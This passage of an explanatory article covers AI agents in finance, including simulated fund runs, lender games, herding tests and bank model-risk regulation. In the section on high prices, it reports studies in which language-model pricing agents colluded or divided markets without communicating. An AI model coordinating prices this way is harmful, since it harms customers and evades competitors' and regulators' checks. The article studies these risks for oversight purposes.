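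More capable models resembled each other more, while coming from the same developer made no reliable difference. If that holds generally, spreading work across suppliers helps less than a risk manager would expect. But the analysis covers only seven models, compared in 21 overlapping pairs. The similarity that Ross and colleagues measure also includes sensible reactions, since two good analysts would respond similarly to the same trend.

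Similar behaviour is useful when the models are right. In a simulated market for one share, whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90, prices followed the value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Ross and colleagues then gave every AI trader the same eight comments each round, claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. With these comments, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large when all the traders were AI models as when all were random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. The test was extreme, because the comments also told the traders to use the lower value and no trader had a different source of information.

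### The redemption game

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, replaces human investors with AI agents in a standard model of withdrawals from an investment fund. The danger in this model comes from what investors expect each other to do.

The fund has 50 investors with one share each. Thirty of them must choose whether to withdraw now or stay, and the other 20 always stay. Anyone who withdraws gets 1. To pay that out, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it sells in a hurry, and those who stay bear the loss. If W investors withdraw, each investor who stays gets

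(50 − 1.25 × W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

where θ, a number from 0 to 1, measures how good the fund's investments are. The best choice therefore depends on the others. With θ at 0.6, the payoffs are:

| Other investors who withdraw | Payoff from withdrawing | Payoff from staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 29 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

When θ is between 0.5 and about 0.77, the best choice depends on what everyone expects the others to do. If they expect the others to stay, staying is best and all of them gain. If they expect a rush, withdrawing is best and the rush happens. Below 0.5 withdrawing is always better, and above about 0.77 staying is always better.

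Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. The first used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error that is much simpler than a language model. Each Q-learner keeps an estimate of what withdrawing and staying are worth, usually picks the higher one, and after each round sets

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff

After 500,000 rounds, the Q-learners all withdrew when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. This was the best outcome except between 0.50 and 0.56, where everyone would have gained a little by staying.

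The researchers then added the risk of default. Investors who stayed got the full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff unchanged. In theory this shouldn't affect anyone's choice, but the Q-learners kept withdrawing until θ reached about 0.85, well into the range where staying is always better.

The update rule explains why. Suppose θ is 0.8 and a Q-learner correctly values staying at 1.6. Five defaults in a row reduce that estimate to 0.94, below the guaranteed 1 from withdrawing. The chance of such a run is about 1 in 3,000, but it is likely to happen over many thousands of rounds. From then on the Q-learner withdraws, so it rarely gets the good results that would correct its estimate. When Anand and colleagues made defaults less costly and kept the average return the same, excess withdrawals fell.

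The second kind of agent was a language model, DeepSeek's R1. Each of the 30 investors was a separate request with identical wording. When one choice was clearly better, all the agents made it, and default risk barely affected their choices. When the best choice depended on what the others did, they split. Some predicted that the others would recognise that staying was best for everyone, so they stayed. Others predicted a rush to withdraw, or treated the other investors as equally likely to stay or withdraw, and withdrew. The agents' arithmetic was almost perfect, including the number of withdrawals at which staying stops being worthwhile, so they disagreed only about what the others would do.

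The language models became more predictable when each received its own slightly different, imprecise estimate of θ. They all reasoned that investors would withdraw below some cut-off, and their withdrawals matched the theory. The Q-learners withdrew too often when the estimates were imprecise, but no longer all at once.

So agents built on the same model don't necessarily act alike when a decision is finely balanced, and agents that do act alike may settle on a bad choice. The game can't show how often AI agents would cause a real run, because the fund can't suspend withdrawals, investors can't talk to each other, and no buyers step in when the assets become cheap. The study has no human players and tests only one language model, now an old one. It infers what the model believed from the model's written reasoning, which may not show how it reached its answers. The model also withdrew less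 often when the request didn't mention a fund.

### Lenders who won't wait

A game closer to the loan example has eight lenders and one borrower, whose debts fall due before most of its investments pay off. Each lender can demand repayment or extend its loan. If they all extend, everyone gets paid, but each early repayment may force the borrower to sell assets at a discount.

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) ran this game five times with each of seven recent language models, using the same model for all the lenders in a run. The borrower defaulted in 29 of the 35 runs, and in 26 of those before its first investments paid off. In a similar game with 15 depositors and a bank, the bank failed in 27 of 35 runs. With DeepSeek's model, the bank survived every run but the borrower always defaulted, so a model's result in one situation is a poor guide to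 its result in another.

These failure rates depend heavily on the experiment's design. Fu and colleagues chose settings that made failure likely without coordination, and they had no human players for comparison. Each agent gave a probability of withdrawing, and a program then used that probability to decide at random whether the agent withdrew. A depositor that gave a probability of only 10% in each of the 12 rounds would have a 72% chance of withdrawing at some point.

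Comparing versions of the game is more informative. When the borrower could ask lenders to sign an unpaid agreement to wait, it repaid everyone in 22 of 35 runs, up from six. Paying lenders to commit worked less well, partly because the promised payments added to the borrower's debts. Agreements worked best when many lenders signed early. A real borrower in trouble can also negotiate such an agreement, but it must reach its lenders before their systems have all demanded repayment.

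### Herding and steadier traders

People also rush to get their money out. Fu and colleagues cite Silicon Valley Bank, whose depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day in March 2023. So the useful comparison is between AI agents and people, and on one narrow measure the agents do better.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested four language models in an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals. Each trader gets a private hint about whether an asset is worth a lot or a little, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or does nothing. Traders herd if they ignore their own hint and follow the crowd. The models acted on their own hints in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models disregarded their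 hints because of earlier trades in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and when they did, they usually traded against the crowd.

The models still had some human-like quirks. They made very few rational decisions when the researchers used red for good news and green for bad. When the instructions explained how to maximise profit, the models followed the crowd more often where that was profitable, though still reluctantly.

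This result doesn't settle the worry about similar models, because every trader in the experiment had a separate hint. If a hundred firms buy the same data and run it through the same model, they will all sell together even if each acts faithfully on its own analysis. Hansen and Lee say their study doesn't address this problem. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), no experiment has tested whether agents defer to each other more in a crisis.

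*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models in simulated markets kept prices near the true value, with fewer booms and crashes than people produce, but that their final results were also more alike. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) found less rational behaviour, with models following price trends as people do, though more in some kinds of market than in others.

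### High prices without an agreement

Similar systems can also coordinate in ways that benefit their owners and harm customers. Suppose two lenders charge 8% and each earns $5 million a year. If one cuts its rate to 7%, it earns $7 million for a year, until the other matches the cut and both earn $3 million a year. Compared with staying at 8%, the first lender gains $2 million in the first year and loses $2 million in each later year. A system that learns from its own profits may therefore stay at 8% without communicating with its rival.

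In simulations, Q-learners have reached such prices by themselves. But *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes two practical barriers: Q-learners often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models need no such training and take instructions in plain words, so a firm could use them immediately. Anand and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models that set prices learned to collude, and *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another study in which simulated firms run by language models divided up markets without contacting each other. Coordination was easier for the vending machine agents that discussed a minimum price, because they could send emails.

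The main objection is that these experiments use nearly identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that real firms use different models, have private instructions and information, and update their systems at different times. A lender whose system puts more weight on winning customers might cut its rate immediately and end the collusion.

### How different are firms in practice?

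The same objection applies to runs and to shared errors. Banks using the same model can make different decisions because each has its own customer records, risk limits and instructions. The redemption game supports this, since small differences in information were enough to stop the Q-learners from all withdrawing together. Models from different developers can also disagree widely, as ChatGPT and DeepSeek did about Chinese companies.

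Differences between firms reduce shared errors only if they affect the decision. Two banks with different customers may still use the same economic forecast, and if it is wrong, both will misjudge every borrower whose assessment depends on it. The size of the shared error matters less than how much of the market shares it. Refused borrowers can go elsewhere if lenders using the same faulty system make 5% of business loans, but most can't if those lenders make 80%. The problem is older than language models. Ross and colleagues point to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when trading programs with similar rules helped to briefly wipe out nearly $1 trillion of market value.

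### Dependence on a few suppliers

Many financial firms buy their AI from the same few companies. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 76% of the financial firms surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's, so at least 33% used both OpenAI's and Google's. The three largest cloud companies, which rent out the computers that run such systems, served more than 80% of the firms.

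In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three suppliers in each category made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. Outside companies supplied a third of all AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. A new edition of the survey was due in 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

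These figures are better evidence of the risk that a supplier fails than of the risk that firms make the same mistake. If a large supplier goes offline, all its customers lose the service at once, whatever they use it for. The credit rating agency Moody's has warned of this, according to Eastern Eye's *Why Moody's is warning banks not to become too dependent on AI*, though it noted that banks could use several suppliers or open-source models. But two banks that use OpenAI don't share lending errors if one uses it to answer emails and the other to assess loans. Neither survey's figures show how many lenders base the same kind of decision on the same model.

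Supervisors know they lack this information. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across countries, found in 2025 that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI adoption. According to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption*, authorities lack agreed definitions of AI and have difficulty judging which AI services are critical. Anand and colleagues recommend that regulators collect data on the types of AI that investors use. In November 2026, the European Central Bank concluded that the same technology can expose firms to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

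A bank can measure part of the problem by running past loan applications through models from two suppliers. If each model wrongly refuses 10% of sound borrowers and their errors are unrelated, both will refuse the same borrower for about 1% of sound borrowers. If both refuse the same 6%, the second supplier can still keep the bank running during an outage, but its model will repeat 60% of the first one's wrongful refusals.

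## Who is responsible, and what do the rules require?

The laws on accounts, lending and directors' duties make no exception for software. A bank is therefore responsible if a faulty AI model leads it to refuse sound borrowers, even if another company supplied the model, and executives are responsible for the accounts they sign, even if an AI agent prepared them. Rules specific to AI in finance are newer and have more gaps. Since April 2026, the main US guidance on testing banks' models has excluded agents and generative AI (systems, such as language models, that produce new content).

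### Executives answer for the figures

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company with publicly traded shares to certify every quarterly and annual report. They confirm that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially false statement, and that they are responsible for internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors in the company's accounts. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules can face up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they did so wilfully. In the UK, directors may approve annual accounts only if they are satisfied that these give a true and fair view.

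If an agent records a $2 million loan as revenue and the CFO signs the accounts without noticing, the CFO has probably committed no crime, because the criminal penalties require knowledge. But the company must correct its accounts if the error is material, and the error suggests its internal controls failed. Management must assess those controls every year, and at larger companies the auditor gives a separate opinion on them. If the control was a person approving the agent's entries, the company needs evidence that this person could catch such errors, which many reviewers in experiments failed to do.

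The auditor can't simply accept the agent's explanation either. US auditing standards treat evidence as more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company. An auditor who uses information the company produced, including an agent's memo, has to test whether it is accurate and complete. In this example, a letter from the bank confirming the $2 million loan would expose the error.

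The law is more lenient about forecasts and business decisions. A forecast that proves wrong is not usually a breach of duty, and courts mostly ask whether the directors informed themselves properly and acted in good faith. Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, has a statute that protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. The statute doesn't mention AI systems, so a board is better protected if it relies on a CFO who has tested an agent's simulation than if it relies on the simulation itself.

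### How banks manage model risk

Banks also test, document and monitor the models they use in decisions, a practice called model risk management. Suppose a bank has a statistical formula that predicts which small firms will default within a year. The bank first records what the formula is for. Before anyone uses it, validators check whether its design and data make sense, and compare its predictions with what happened to past borrowers.

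Monitoring continues after that. If the formula predicts a default rate of 2% for 5,000 borrowers, the bank should see about 100 defaults. Chance alone would rarely move that number by more than about 20, so 150 defaults would show that something had changed.

The people who test the formula must also be able to object to it. US regulators call this "effective challenge", which requires expertise, independence from the formula's developers, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

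A general-purpose language model fits this process badly. It has no fixed purpose, so good results on summarising contracts are no evidence that it can assess loans. Its supplier can update it after the bank has finished testing, and the bank usually can't inspect the training data. Validators can test the default formula with high and low values of each input, but they can't cover the range of contracts, emails and instructions that a language model might receive. Its output is also often text, which is harder to compare with outcomes than a predicted default rate.

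In June, members of the UK's AI Consortium, which includes firms and regulators, said that firms often class generative AI as high risk under existing frameworks, which makes it hard to match controls to the actual use (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). Participants in one of its workshops suggested managing risk for the whole system, and testing both the system and its parts, because suppliers can update the parts separately. For a bank, that means validating a specific agent, model version and set of tools for a specific use, such as reviewing small-business loans, and repeating the tests when any part changes.

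### The United States

From 2011 until April 2026, the main US guidance on model risk was SR 11-7, a letter from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI and agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose controls for them through their ordinary risk management. It still covers other AI models.

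The regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, and they exclude simple arithmetic in spreadsheets. This definition would cover the churn formula in Pang and Sayama's simulator but not a spreadsheet that divides cash flow by debt payments. The guidance also does not cover a language model's prediction in words, although that is the hardest of the three to check.

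The new guidance is also weaker than its title might suggest. Regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. SR 11-7 had a section on the duties of boards and senior management, but the new guidance's section on roles calls for clear accountability without mentioning the board.

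In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a public request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners to use in assessing generative AI and agents. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that federal agencies adopted the document's term for AI, "Super Intelligence", after an executive order. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

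The OCC's examiners look at what a system can do more than at how sophisticated it is. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors, including the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, and how much the system does by itself. These factors place each use in one of four illustrative tiers. The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the most critical tier and AI-assisted assessment of loan applications in the second, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).

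The OCC also addresses the weaknesses that make language models hard to validate. Its examiners may ask whether a bank tests whether a model's answers vary, and whether suppliers must warn the bank before changing the model. They may also doubt the value of human review if one person has to approve too many outputs too quickly, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026).

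Examiners had already begun asking such questions. In October Reuters reported that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC wanted to know what limits banks place on agents, whether they can trace agents' decisions, and how they would shut an agent down (carried by Khaleej Times as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). So a bank may have to answer detailed questions about its agents even though no AI-specific rule applies to it.

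### The United Kingdom

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, set out five principles in *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. They cover identifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to limit the remaining risk. The principles apply to any model that informs business decisions, including models for financial reporting, regardless of the technology or who built it, and they do not exclude generative AI. A named senior manager has to take responsibility for the overall framework.

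The principles apply only to banks that have the PRA's approval to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The PRA still expects all firms to manage the risks of their models (*PS6/23*, 2023). The PRA has since updated the principles, according to its online rulebook, so banks need the current version from the Bank of England's website.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, has chosen to apply its existing rules to AI. On 19 October 2026 the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was accountable for them, and that staff had no clear way to raise problems when they appeared. The FCA expects senior managers to take reasonable steps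 to understand and limit AI risks in their areas.

The FCA also plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to serious AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The article also reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full October survey by the Bank of England and the FCA had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

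### The European Union and Singapore

The EU's AI Act, unlike the US and UK guidance, is binding law written specifically for AI. It came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The two financial uses it classes as high-risk are assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk or setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. AI that detects financial fraud is exempt from the credit category.

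Most of the systems in this field fall outside the high-risk category because they analyse companies. The credit category does not cover an agent that reviews a manufacturer's loan application, but it may cover one that scores a self-employed plumber's credit.

The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, and design it so that people can oversee it. A lender that uses the system must keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. But a lender that uses a general-purpose chatbot to score individual applicants can count as the developer of a high-risk system, which carries heavier duties.

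The EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. A lender should take its deadline from the current consolidated text, not the 2024 version.

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, explicitly covering generative AI and agents. Boards and senior managers would be responsible for overseeing AI risk. Each institution would list its AI uses and rate them by their possible impact, their complexity and how much it relies on them. Institutions would have 12 months to adapt once the final guidelines came out. Such guidelines don't have the force of law, but they influence how the authority judges an institution.

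### A lender that tightens credit

Suppose a US national bank with $50 billion in assets lends to small firms whose cash flow is at least 1.25 times their yearly debt payments. The bank's AI agent simulates a downturn and recommends raising the minimum to 1.40. This would exclude loans with ratios between 1.25 and 1.40, which earn 2.5% a year before losses. When one of these borrowers defaults, the bank loses half the loan.

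In a normal year, 2% of these borrowers default, which costs 1.0% and leaves a profit of 1.5%. In the simulated downturn, 6% default, which costs 3.0% and turns the profit into a loss of 0.5%. The loans lose money if more than 5% of borrowers default, so the recommendation depends on where the 6% came from. It also depends on how likely the downturn is. If its probability is p, the expected profit in percent is

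1.5 × (1 − p) − 0.5 × p = 1.5 − 2p

On average, refusing these loans pays off only if the downturn is more than 75% likely. The bank might still have a good reason to refuse them at a lower probability, for example if it couldn't absorb the loss in a bad year, but it should write that reason down. An agent that reports only the loss in the downturn leaves out the main question, which is how likely the downturn is.

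Different people need different parts of the record.

| Who needs it | What the bank should be able to show | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Independent validators | How well the default formula predicted past defaults, where the downturn's figures came from, and whether repeated runs give the same recommendation | Guidance for the formula, the bank's own policies for the agent |
| The risk committee | The 5% and 75% thresholds, the alternatives, and who made the decision | Directors' duties |
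| The external auditor | That the forecast is consistent with the money set aside for bad loans | Accounting and auditing rules |
| OCC examiners | What the agent may do, who approved its output, its log, and how to stop it | Supervisors' existing powers |
| A refused applicant | The main reasons for the refusal | Lending law |

US lenders must set aside money for the losses they expect over the life of their loans, based on reasonable and supportable forecasts. If a bank thinks a downturn is likely enough to refuse new customers but assumes a normal economy in its accounts, its auditor will want to know why.

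The bank's most specific duty is to the applicant. It generally has 30 days from receiving a small business's complete application to tell the business its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the main reasons or explain how to obtain them, though a business with revenue above $1 million may have to request them in writing. "Cash flow too low relative to debt payments" is probably an adequate reason, but "Did not meet our internal standards" is not. For a bakery refused with a ratio of 1.30, the cash flow reason is accurate if a fixed rule applies the 1.40 minimum, but it may not be if a language model judges each application.

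The bank's level of risk also depends on who acts on the recommendation. If a committee approves the new minimum and staff apply it, the use resembles the OCC's second tier. If the agent changes the minimum and starts refusing applicants by itself, the use resembles the most critical tier, even with the same model and simulation.

### Whether existing rules are enough

Many regulators and banks think existing rules are enough. In July Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top bank regulator, said that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technologies (Campbell, *Fed's Bowman*, 2026). Two US bank trade groups asked for voluntary guidance on AI agents (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use*, 2026). The FCA told members of parliament in October that it wasn't asking for new powers over AI. The lender case partly supports this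 view, because existing law already covers the bank's accounts, its explanations to applicants and its directors' conduct.

Detailed rules also have drawbacks. They can go out of date within months, and the Bank of England's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reports that firms at UK roundtables in late 2025 said traditional validation was already slowing the use of AI. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that regulators excluded generative AI from the April guidance because the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework, not because governance doesn't apply.

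Critics reply that general duties leave unclear how much testing is enough. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the April guidance for leaving bankers to work out the risks of agents themselves. In the UK, the lawyer David Rundle says that the FCA's examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). A senior manager who must take "reasonable steps" may learn whether those steps were reasonable only after something goes wrong. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November that developers still struggle to make models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable", as CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports.

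Personal accountability also can't deal with errors that many firms share, because no executive can see what other banks' models are doing. The Mills Review, a study of AI in consumer finance that the FCA published in July 2026, concluded that the UK's principles are a sound basis but that supervising firms one by one is no longer enough, according to Mondaq's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*. Shared errors are the strongest case for new requirements, and the first should probably be a duty to report which models firms use for which decisions.

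It is easier to hold a bank accountable for lending too freely than for lending too little. The bank, its auditors and its examiners can all see defaults, but if the bank wrongly refuses 1,000 sound borrowers, its accounts won't show the mistake. The bank could check by lending to a random sample of the firms that the new minimum excludes. With 200 loans of $100,000 each, it would lose about $100,000 a year if the downturn came and earn about $300,000 a year if it didn't. About 12 defaults in the first year would support the agent's forecast, while about four would suggest that the bank was turning away good customers.
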